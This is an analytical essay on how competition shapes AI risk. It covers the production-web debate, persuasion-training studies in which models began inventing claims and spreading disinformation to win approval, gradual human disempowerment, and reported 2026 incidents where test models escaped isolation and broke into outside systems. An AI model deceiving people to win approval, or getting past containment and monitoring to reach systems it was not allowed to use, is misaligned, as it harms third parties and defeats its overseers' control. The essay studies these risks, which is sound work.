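In the comments on Critch's post, Christiano argued that the story leaves out its most important step. An AI system is aligned with its owners if it tries to do what they want. A company run by such a system would automate, trade and invest like any other, but would do so for its shareholders, who need water and oxygen. If water became scarce, the system should work as hard to secure it as other systems work to secure electricity for factories. Christiano also asked why an automated chief executive would not tell the board what was happening. He concluded that the companies in the story must be misaligned and that the main puzzle was why their shareholders fared so badly.

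Critch replied with an example in which an automated chief executive at first meets the directors regularly so that they can correct it. These meetings slow the company down, and its rivals are cutting theirs, so the directors tell it to act without them. It warns that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that all boards keep the meetings, but they fail to agree on this, possibly in part because of antitrust law.

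Critch also thought of alignment as a matter of degree. If each decision preserved 99.99% of what the directors wanted and the losses compounded, about 37% would remain after 10,000 decisions and practically nothing after a million.

Christiano answered that an AI that drifts away from its owners' wishes whenever they stop checking is a standard example of a misaligned system. Another participant suggested that the disagreement might depend on how much work the checks require. If a small team could do them in a couple of days, the system was only slightly misaligned to begin with, but the problem was much more serious if the checks took a large share of the effort that went into training it.

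Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how quickly competition would leave behind people who spend money on human needs. Christiano imagined someone who saves 95% of their income in a world where the average is 99%. He estimated that this person's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate, the share falls by only about 31%. People could therefore pay for their own safety and comfort for a very long time.

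A lower rate of return does far more damage than the cost of looking after people, as in Bostrom's example of people who earn 10% a year on their capital while machines earn 20%. A loyal AI would earn its owner the higher return, which supports Christiano's view that alignment matters more than that cost.

Critch thought companies and countries with humane values would keep up by copying or investing in those that cared only about growth. The growth-seeking parts of different organizations would then cooperate, because they shared a simple aim, and together they would push everyone else aside. Christiano found this implausible because an American firm that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose money, so the market would select against such cooperation. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less, but this does not explain why they would also cooperate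 against their owners.

Shulman joined the discussion to argue that governments could step in. A few powers account for much of the world's economy and even more of its AI industry. They regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers honestly told them that the path they were on would kill everyone, he expected them to force a change of course. Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would give up control in a race that ended in human extinction this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power.

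Christiano and Shulman make a good case that competition for profit does not by itself explain why people die in the production web. The story also needs AI systems that fail their owners, or a war. Critch, however, shows that competition can affect how faithful the systems are, because owners may accept a less reliable one to save time. Which point matters more depends on how much faithfulness slows a company down. A company has no competitive reason to give up a faithful system that is as fast as any other, but if the system is faithful only when people regularly check its work, a company with close rivals has a strong reason to check less often.

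Critch agreed with another commenter that solving either alignment or coordination would make the story much less plausible. He argued that companies already have good reasons to make AI do what they want, while few researchers work on how companies and countries could bargain with each other. Christiano's question also concerns only shareholders. People who own nothing would have no company working for them, so they would still depend on governments even if every AI served its owners perfectly.

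### Training language models to win customers

El and Zou (2025) tested a small part of this problem in *Moloch's Bargain*. "Moloch" is the blogger Scott Alexander's name for competition that leaves everyone worse off. El and Zou trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news events. Each task used 1,024 real product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

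In each round of training, the model wrote two versions of a message. A larger model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 people with different personalities, who each explained what they thought of the two versions and chose one. In the simpler method, the model learned only from the version that most of them preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what they had said. The models had instructions to remain truthful.

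Both methods usually made the models more persuasive. After training with text feedback, Qwen beat its original version in 50.5% of sales contests, 53.0% of election contests and 57.5% of social media contests. The figures for Llama were 55.9%, 54.9% and 52.4%. People also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

Another model, GPT-4o, then looked for harmful content. The table gives the share of messages it flagged before and after training with text feedback:

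| Behavior | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populism in elections | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging unsafe behavior on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

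In one sales pitch, the trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. In a post about a bombing, it changed the number of deaths from 78 to 80.

### How strong the evidence is

El and Zou mostly emphasize relative increases, which look large because the starting rates were low. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. This is the clearest result, since all three rounds of checking gave nearly the same figures. The 14% rise in Llama's misleading sales pitches, about three or four more pitches in 1,024, is much less certain. In two of the three rounds, GPT-4o flagged the same share before and after training.

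The result also depends on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by traits such as age, education and income. Populism and misleading sales pitches again increased on average, by 19% and 18%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell by about 6%. The human test confirmed that training made Llama's descriptions more persuasive, but did not examine whether the misleading descriptions caused the improvement. Unlike the simulated customers, real ones might also discover that a claim was false and stop buying.

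It is also doubtful that rivalry between companies caused the increase. During training, both competing messages came from the same model, and no company could lose market share. A monopolist that wanted more sales could have trained its model in the same way. The experiment is therefore better evidence for Christiano's account, in which systems learn to win approval because approval is easy to measure, than for Critch's account of competing firms. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) points out that the experiment leaves open whether models would become more deceptive in long-running competition without training to win.

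### Related experiments from 2026

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect without any competitor. They had language models play prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey court and rewarded them for convincing another model, playing a juror, that the defendant was guilty. Each prosecutor received a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify invented claims more reliably than in an open-ended debate. When the juror was hard to convince, the models went from inventing about one claim per case to more than six after 100 training steps. The smaller model's average effect on the juror's estimated probability of conviction rose from 49 to 86 percentage points.

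False claims and pressure on the juror were among the tactics most closely associated with success, but so were some legitimate tactics, such as logical argument. The reward did not distinguish between them. The models may have made some of the false claims unintentionally, because they also became worse at recognizing their own false claims. However, after Wei and colleagues trained the models to spot such claims almost perfectly, the models used about as many improper tactics as before.

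Other studies suggest that more deception does not always bring more success. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents competed in simulated bidding and often deceived even without being told they could. Explicit permission made GPT-5's bids more deceptive but did not help it win more often. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, produced no clear change in deception, while training aimed at honesty made the model lie less often. Both results fit the view that what developers reward matters at least as much as whether a rival is present.

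Competition would matter more when a company has to decide whether to give up some persuasiveness for honesty. Wei and colleagues subtracted points whenever a model used an improper tactic. This more than halved the number of such tactics, but the models became only about a quarter more persuasive during training, much less than without the penalty. First training the larger model on honest examples from a stronger one made this loss smaller. It then used about 60% fewer improper tactics and became nearly 50% more persuasive. A company that used the penalty might still lose customers to rivals that didn't, unless the customers could tell which claims were false.

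El and Zou ran into a real safeguard of this kind when they tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election messages. OpenAI's system rejected the job because it does not allow training on election content. They encountered no similar restriction on sales or social media. They could still study elections by training Qwen and Llama, which anyone can download and modify.

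## Gradual disempowerment: how people lose influence without a takeover

The production web is a story about companies. In their January 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues raised a similar worry about whole societies. They argued that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many ordinary decisions to use AI, even if no system or group tried to seize power.

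*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls people permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. By that definition, people could be disempowered and still be numerous and well off. Depending on machines does not by itself disempower people, since cities already depend on their power grids.

### Why institutions have served people

A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. These people can quit, strike, stop buying or disobey, so an institution that treats them badly takes a risk. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions have roughly served human interests only because they needed people. Once AI can replace people at lower cost, a company or government can grow without them. Managers and officials who keep people involved anyway will fall behind rivals who don't.

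Much of people's influence over the economy comes from spending, because companies make what their customers will pay for. If wages fall because machines do most of the work, people have less to spend, and more land, energy and research go to whatever other buyers want, such as data centers. People may also let AI systems shop and invest for them, and those systems may not use even the money people still have very closely in line with their wishes.

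Culture has also depended on people staying alive and productive. A belief that made its followers stop working or looking after their children tended to disappear along with them. That limit goes away when AI does the work. Tom Davidson, who criticizes much of the paper in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, considers this one of its best points. AI systems can also produce huge numbers of stories, songs and artificial companions. If companies keep the ones that best hold people's attention, what remains may not be good for anyone.

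States have so far needed people to enforce their orders. In 1917, soldiers in Petrograd joined the crowds they were supposed to disperse, and the tsar abdicated within days. A government with automated police and weapons would not have to worry about its forces changing sides.

### A state that lives on AI profits

Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI to countries that depend on oil revenue. A government funded by oil needs its citizens' work less and often gives them less say. The same could happen with AI. For example, a hypothetical country taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%. AI then makes its economy four times as large, but wages fall from 60% of national income to 5%.

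| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| National income | $1,000 billion | $4,000 billion |
| Wages | $600 billion | $200 billion |
| Profits | $400 billion | $3,800 billion |
| Tax on wages | $180 billion | $60 billion |
| Tax on profits | $80 billion | $760 billion |
| Total revenue | $260 billion | $820 billion |

Wages after tax fall from an average of $21,000 per person to $7,000, but the government can afford to pay everyone $20,000 a year. These payments cost $400 billion and leave $420 billion for everything else, far more than the government had before. People now have $27,000 on average, more than before, but about three quarters of it depends on the government's continued willingness to pay.

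Workers also have less power to reduce the government's revenue by striking. Before AI, a month-long general strike that stopped all production would have cost the government about $22 billion, a twelfth of its yearly revenue. With AI, if the machines keep running, the same strike would cost it $5 billion in lost wage tax, or 0.6% of yearly revenue.

The government's priorities might change too. Before AI, a policy that raised wages by 1% brought in $1.8 billion a year, more than twice as much as one that raised profits by 1%. Afterward, the wage policy brings in $0.6 billion and the profit policy $7.6 billion. A finance minister choosing between better schools and more electricity for data centers would then have a stronger fiscal reason to choose the electricity.

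Suppose a neighboring country now offers AI companies a tax rate of 10%. If the government matches it, total revenue falls to $440 billion, and the payments to citizens leave only $40 billion for hospitals, courts and everything else. If it doesn't, the companies may leave. A world government would have no neighbor to undercut it, but automation alone would still take away people's leverage by leaving the government little financial reason to listen to them.

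Citizens could still vote the government out. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive a change in where the government's money comes from. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians as teachers, soldiers and nurses, so its example doesn't show whether those institutions would survive if the government no longer needed people's work.

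### How one loss leads to another

People's losses of influence over the economy, culture and the state could speed each other up. In the example, AI companies pay most of the taxes, so the government has a reason to relax rules they dislike. The companies can also spend part of their profits on lobbying and on media that present further automation as normal. If voters accept that view, officials meet less opposition when they automate the next public office. People with little income are also less able to fund newspapers or campaigns of their own.

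*Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture at the start of this spiral, because culture shapes the values people use to govern. Its evidence is social media, where algorithms have for more than a decade helped decide what people read. That shows how machines can select culture, but it is weak evidence for the rest of the spiral, because people kept their jobs and votes throughout.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) uses a scenario set around 2049 to show why a government might not step in. Officials rush to help whenever an industry visibly collapses, but ignore the slow decline in people's economic role. Elections continue, but representatives approve AI recommendations that nobody can understand.

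One of the paper's authors, responding to Davidson's criticism, wrote that the most worrying form of this spiral was a culture that encouraged people to hand over as much power to AI as quickly as possible. Davidson agreed that culture might shift that way, but said the paper had not made clear why the three domains, which start out healthy, would not keep each other healthy. Rich and well-informed citizens could pay for media they like and vote for politicians who protect their income. Neither had a way to estimate which direction was more likely.

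### Why obedient AI may not be enough

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if every AI system faithfully did what its operator wanted, because most operators would be companies and government departments with their own goals, such as growing or collecting tax. Human employees sometimes object or leak documents for reasons of conscience. AI systems loyal to the institution would pursue its goals without that resistance.

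In an online debate about the paper, Kulveit gave the British tax authority as an example. Its predecessors began collecting customs for the king around the thirteenth century. Early kings could decide what to collect and how to spend it. The authority still bears His Majesty's name, but the present king has practically no say in taxes or spending. Kulveit thought people might likewise remain the official owners of companies and rulers of states they no longer controlled.

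Another participant objected that kings did not lose power so quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, James II was overthrown, and later monarchs gave up what was left partly because they knew what could happen to them. By this analogy, AI would take over some countries violently, and others would then surrender peacefully.

The participants also disagreed about what it means for an AI to be aligned. Another online discussion, *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, includes the claim that today's technical plans are necessary but not sufficient. One commenter replied that corrigible AI, which lets people correct it, would solve this problem. That depends on who can correct the AI. If only a company's managers can, corrigibility protects them but not necessarily anyone else.

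### "Erosion of control"

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a similar process from the point of view of national security, which they call the erosion of control. It has three parts:

- **Self-reinforcing dependence.** AI first writes emails and does office work, then manages projects, departments and supply chains. It makes business so fast and complicated that companies need more AI to keep up.
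- **Irreversible entanglement.** Essential services come to rely on AI, and people forget how to do the work themselves. Switching the systems off would then be as costly as shutting down a power grid.
- **Cession of authority.** A country that removed AI from its armed forces would be at the mercy of others, so even a government that wanted to take back control could not afford to.

Competition drives the first and third parts directly, because companies and armies that insist on human decisions fall behind. The second could happen without any rivals. A national railway with no competitors might automate its signals to save money, and after 20 years have nobody left who could operate them by hand.

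Hendrycks and colleagues mainly propose that states deter each other from grabbing power through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that tries. This would do little about a gradual loss of control, because there would be no such project to sabotage. They also advise governments to adopt AI in the military and the economy to stay competitive, which adds to the pressure they describe. But they also say that people must keep meaningful control over military decisions and that governments should soften the effects of rapid automation.

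### What to watch and what to do

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several indicators of declining human influence. In the economy, governments could track the share of income that goes to wages and how much spending and corporate decision-making AI controls. In culture, they could estimate how much of what people read and watch comes from AI. In the state, they could track how complicated laws have become and how large a part AI plays in courts, policymaking and security.

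These numbers would all be hard to interpret. Wages could become a smaller share of income while people grew richer from their investments. A count of judges who use AI would include both those who use it to find precedents, who may have more control over a case than before, and those who sign whatever it drafts, who have less. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists three research priorities: distinguishing AI use that helps people from use that displaces them, finding the point beyond which people cannot recover their influence, and measuring which remedies work.

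Some proposed remedies limit AI directly. Governments could require human oversight of important decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax AI income to support people and subsidize their participation in key areas. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such limits sacrifice some of AI's benefits, which would give companies and countries an incentive to get around them.

Other remedies are meant to make people more effective. Democracies could develop faster and more representative ways to make decisions, and people could have AI delegates that bargain for them at machine speed. Delegates would hold up better under competition because they don't require anyone to slow down. But they would have to represent their owners faithfully, and poor people would need access to good ones. Kulveit and colleagues also want research on how to align a whole society's institutions with people, which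 they say nobody yet knows how to do.

### Who would own the machines

Davidson finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing as it stands. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own the companies, and AI could invest the income for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, copying them might keep their wages low, as in Hanson's scenario, and governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. He expects a small group of people to become enormously powerful, rather than all of humanity to lose out.

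Kulveit replied that property and taxes both depend on the state, so people would need to trust it more than ever. Another author added that someone who can still work may survive losing their savings, while a pensioner may not survive losing their pension. He also noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. A critic answered that these investment restrictions would limit AI systems at least as much as people. The restrictions therefore help explain why a few investors might pull ahead of everyone else, but not why AI would pull ahead of those investors.

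Owning the machines might also give people control over culture, since those with money decide what sells. Kulveit thought this was partly backward, because culture shapes what people want to buy. He noted that people in India and Pakistan, many with hardly any money, run some of the anonymous accounts that influence right-wing debate in the United States. Davidson countered that humans would still own the AI systems that produced the culture. He also expected that people harmed by bad content would lose status, and that others would copy those who were doing well.

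### Would good advisers prevent it?

Like Shulman in the debate about the production web, Davidson expects truthful AI advisers to warn leaders in time if developers solve alignment. He finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies could then lose their power by accident. They would be few enough to reach an agreement, and they would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

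Kulveit doubted that these leaders have that much freedom. A prime minister or chief executive who ignores what the institution needs may not keep the job for long. A law-abiding AI might also tell someone that only a massive reform of the government would help, but that it cannot assist with anything that might destabilize the government.

Another coauthor described two competing teams of people and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B tells its AI to do the same but keep the humans in charge. He predicted that Team A would win and that its humans would no longer be in power.

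An alignment researcher replied with a rough calculation. Suppose B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead. If aligning its AI doesn't slow B down, B wins about half the time, because its AI can compete just as hard as A's and still look after its owners. Keeping people alive takes few resources, since feeding everyone uses around 1% of the world's output today. If B has to spend an extra month on alignment, it wins only when its lead is more than a month, which happens in a third of cases. If that month's work succeeds half the time, B wins and stays in control in one case out of six.

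One in six is a poor result, but the researcher thought B would need the extra month of checks only once, because aligned systems could then help align their successors. The paper predicts a permanent need for checks. If each new generation of AI required another month of them, three generations would use up even the largest lead in the example. The same problem appears in Critch's example of an automated chief executive, where the directors stop holding meetings because their rivals have stopped.

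Davidson doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for years, because millions of superintelligent systems would be working on alignment. They would probably either solve it or turn out to be working against people, which is a different and more familiar danger. A gradual process would also give people time to understand it and respond. He estimated that all of humanity losing power even with alignment solved was about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

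He also made the best case he could for a future in which everyone loses power, although he thinks it much more plausible that some people would keep theirs. In that future, about 20 companies build advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for different customers. The systems sometimes pursue pointless projects of their own, but they give their users an advantage, and people adopt beliefs that justify using them. Many come to prefer an AI that plays down the long-term danger. A minority still pays for truthful advice, but it has to use the same flawed systems to protect its investments, and it shrinks because its members are less keen to start AI companies.

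In that story, truthful advisers exist and most people choose not to use them. Davidson's objection is therefore much stronger for a handful of leaders who fear losing power than for billions of ordinary users. It also offers little comfort to people who aren't owners or leaders, since they could lose their influence even if owners and leaders kept all of theirs.

### Resistance, conflict and differences between countries

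*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes a different criticism, arguing that scenarios like this one treat people as passive, including only feedback that makes matters worse and leaving out the ways people fight back. It makes the same criticism of Atoosa Kasirzadeh's related account, in which smaller AI harms accumulate until society collapses.

Jedlička draws on many examples of people resisting new technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded protection from AI. Other opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike or tried to sabotage training data. Many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled and may be better at organizing than earlier ones. Jedlička imagines a political struggle between people whose livelihoods depend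 on AI companies and people who have lost their work or independence to AI.

Countries would also react differently. The European Union has strong traditions of market regulation and social security, which might cushion the loss of jobs. China's government can tightly control the technology and what people say about it, while the United States has relied mostly on voluntary measures. Jedlička therefore expects several paths instead of a single worldwide decline.

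He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social change that people bring about because they expect superhuman AI. This change could come before the technology and even prevent it. A warning about disempowerment might then prove wrong because people believed it and acted on it.

This fills a gap, since Kulveit and colleagues say little about open conflict and suggest that an automated security force could contain a revolt. But Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power, and that gradual disempowerment might continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. Resistance also works best while institutions still need people. In the fiscal example, a general strike loses most of its force once tax revenue comes from AI, so opponents would have to act early, when the economy is booming and fewer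 people see a reason to resist.

Differences between countries are a stronger objection if the cautious ones can stay cautious. That depends on how quickly their rivals pull ahead, as it does for limits on copying emulations.

### What researchers have measured

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes itself as the first large, systematic study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants. It looks for signs that a conversation could distort a person's beliefs about reality, their value judgments or their actions. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) applies these categories to education about AI and lists three factors that can make the problem worse: treating the AI as an authority, becoming attached to it and relying on it.

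In some conversations, assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions that involved people's values, and the users appeared to follow them word for word. In a set of user feedback, conversations that could disempower people became more common over time, though the study could not establish why. The increase could reflect changes in the assistants, their users or who gives feedback. The study measures effects on individuals, and a person may let an AI write a difficult message without losing any influence over their government.

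*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) mathematically models a person with an AI adviser. Its disempowerment index is the value the person could have achieved alone minus the value they can expect with the adviser, both judged by their original goals. If someone could have reached 60 alone and can expect 50 with the adviser, the index is 10. If the adviser instead raised the expected value to 80, the index would be −20.

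As the adviser's influence grows in this model, the person becomes less able to achieve their goals by ignoring the advice, even though the goals haven't changed. Good advisers can therefore make people better off while leaving them less able to manage on their own, which makes it less clear that advisers would protect human control. The result depends on an assumption about how influence builds up, and the model leaves out advisers who change what a person wants.

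Researchers still have no agreed way to measure the loss of human influence over a company, a culture or a state. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* concludes that even the narrower case of military AI needs a formal definition first. It suggests that long-term studies might eventually detect the problem before the worst effects occur. No government yet gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits, so the fiscal argument rests on the comparison with oil. There is also no evidence on whether leaders would follow a trusted AI's warning if doing so meant falling behind a rival.

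## Boxing: isolating AI systems when customers pay for connected ones

Commercial AI developers have largely stopped boxing the products they sell, which now browse the web, run code and use other people's software. They still try to isolate their models during testing and training, but in 2026 that isolation failed at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Competition helps explain why the products are connected, but its role in the failures is much less clear.

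### What a boxed system could sell

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined an "oracle," an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They considered physical isolation, the risk that the oracle would manipulate the people who talk to it, and which questions are safe to ask, as summarized in LessWrong's *Oracle AI*. They also discussed utility indifference, designing an AI's goals so that it gains nothing by influencing a particular event, such as its own shutdown. They found that even this narrow kind of AI was hard to control.

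An oracle would have plenty of customers. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman claimed that about 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. A boxed system could answer many of them, although its knowledge would go out of date. OpenAI also used a model to help design a computer chip, and a boxed system could do that too, because engineers can verify a design before anyone builds it. A month before a deadline, the engineers had the model make more improvements and put off reading the ones it had already made until afterward. Automated checks made this reasonably safe, but a gatekeeper who had to understand everything that left the box would have delayed them.

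But an oracle cannot book a flight, test its own code on a live website or chase an unpaid bill. Suppose a bookkeeper who earns $60 an hour needs an hour to settle a supplier's account. Working out what is owed takes 20 minutes, and the other 40 go to finding records and entering the results in several programs. A boxed system saves at most $20 of the bookkeeper's time, however intelligent it is. A connected system whose work takes five minutes to check saves $55.

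A company without rivals could charge up to $20 a job for the boxed system, though it would still be tempted to connect the system and charge more. If a rival sells a connected system for $30 a job, the customer comes out $25 ahead, compared with $20 if the boxed system were free. The boxed system then loses the sale at any price, unless customers expect the connected system's mistakes to cost them more than $5 a job. Customers would probably not include damage to other people in that estimate.

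### How developers connected their systems

ChatGPT could not look anything up when OpenAI released it in November 2022. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all offered some form of web access within four months, and developers later extended their systems from reading web pages to operating computers.

| Date | Company | Product | What it could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Microsoft | Bing chat | Web search |
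| March 2023 | Google | Bard | Web search |
| March 2023 | OpenAI | ChatGPT plugins | Web pages and other companies' services |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Computer use, a test version for developers | Screen, keyboard and mouse |
| December 2024 | Google | Project Mariner, a research prototype | A web browser |
| January 2025 | OpenAI | Operator | A web browser |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Web search for Claude | Web search |
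| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | A virtual computer |
| August 2025 | Anthropic | Claude for Chrome, a limited trial | The user's own browser |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Most programs a person can operate on a screen |

At the Bing launch, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said a race was starting that day. This is unusually direct evidence that a rival affected the timing, though he was talking about the market for web search, which Google dominated. Google opened Bard to the public two days before OpenAI announced its plugins, and three companies showed systems that could operate a browser or computer within about three months. The close timing suggests rivalry, but the companies were also using similar technology, which may have become good enough at about the same time.

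The ambition to build connected AI predates the race. Brockman said that OpenAI's founders were imagining an AI that could use a screen, keyboard and mouse in November 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. He described the past two years as a "connector era," in which an AI could use a program only if someone had written a link for it. Many programs had no link, which left the AI "so restricted from helping you." A boxing researcher would call that restriction a safeguard. The interviewer asked whether OpenAI also had to connect directly with users to avoid becoming an interchangeable supplier to companies such as Microsoft. Brockman replied that the main aim was for people to do more with AI.

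Anthropic's record suggests that customers will tolerate some isolation. Its Claude assistant got its own web search two years after rival products did, and the company grew quickly in the meantime. However, businesses could already connect Claude to their own tools, so this restriction was much looser than a box.

### The containment failures of 2026

A company that sells AI systems that can act must train and test them on tasks that involve acting. To find out what a model can do, testers often switch off the safeguards that protect customers, so they must rely mostly on the isolation of the test environment to contain it.

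In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems. It had intended the models to have no internet access and, in most cases, no contact with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around these controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and reached some other outside systems. OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected.

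Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was more critical, saying that OpenAI had lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

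OpenAI had weaker safeguards on its own tests than on its products for customers. The company already had software that monitored models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not used it on these tests. OpenAI estimated that the current version of this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. When OpenAI later repeated the tests with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

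The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed, and the earliest was in April. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real organization's data. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the unauthorized access.

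Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment, had left the connection open. The models mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. One model stopped when it realized its target was real, while an older one carried on.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident in August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, so this was a failure to keep a connected system within its instructions. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, written by a manager at the security company Forescout, draws a similar distinction between models that break through isolation and models that find existing gaps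 in it. Stronger isolation would help with the first problem, but the second requires someone to check for gaps.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model that had played the largest part, Fortune (2026) reported. It began moving risky work into more strongly isolated environments, designed to prevent one compromised system from giving access to the internet or the rest of its network. It also extended monitoring to all tests and reinforcement learning in which models at or above a certain capability use tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, they are expected to pause the activity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

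Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the setup of the test environment. It added software that blocks a model's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to cut off internet access by default in cybersecurity tests, confirm before every test that it is off, and first have the model try to escape under close supervision. Testers should also make sure each task has a solution, because a model with an impossible task may look for answers elsewhere. OpenAI had found the same problem in its own tests.

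### Were the companies in too much of a hurry?

No company has said that it relaxed isolation to keep up with a rival. Anthropic and Irregular both believed the connection was closed, so they did not knowingly give up that safeguard. OpenAI had tested its isolation, and the models escaped through previously unknown flaws. A company without competitors could have made either mistake.

Competition might still have discouraged the checks that would have caught these mistakes, but Anthropic's failure to run its main check sooner looks more like an oversight than a decision to save time. It began its review on July 23 and had found all three incidents by the next day. OpenAI had a stronger financial reason to limit its monitoring, which uses a lot of computing power, but said it had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous.

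The best evidence of haste comes from Anthropic's training. Models learn from large numbers of practice tasks, and in some of these a model can earn a reward by cheating. Anthropic wrote that by spring 2026 it was producing tasks faster than it could vet them. When it stopped to check in April, it flagged problems in more than 10% of the task environments in use. Reviewers also sometimes dismissed correct warnings. Anthropic suspects that the remaining faults made its models more willing to misbehave in the July incidents.

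To test this idea, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. Hurried training can therefore plausibly weaken containment by producing models that try harder to get out. But the experiment used an unusually high concentration of bad tasks, so it cannot show how much ordinary faults contributed. Anthropic also did not say whether it was hurrying because of rivals, customers or its own research plans.

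Some OpenAI staff saw unauthorized internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. In early July, OpenAI fixed part of the problem and resumed testing before it understood how serious the problem was. The company said the leaders handling it in July did not know about the May observations. Poor communication is enough to explain this, though a tight schedule could have made it worse.

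Brockman's interviewer asked why OpenAI had not used its models to test its own defenses sooner. Brockman answered that earlier models would have found much less, and that some of the company's best engineers had started building a stronger isolated environment in the first quarter of the year. OpenAI had therefore anticipated the danger, but the July tests still took place in an environment that the models could escape. This suggests that its defenses were improving more slowly than its models. A race could explain that, but it could also happen in any project whose researchers move faster than its security staff.

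Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing warns investors more generally that its models could develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It also lists the risk that Anthropic will lack the computing power to stay competitive. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said the company was asking investors to fund "a race to more autonomous AI." Companies list almost every conceivable risk in such filings, so this one shows that Anthropic recognizes the competitive pressure but doesn't establish that the pressure caused the July incidents.

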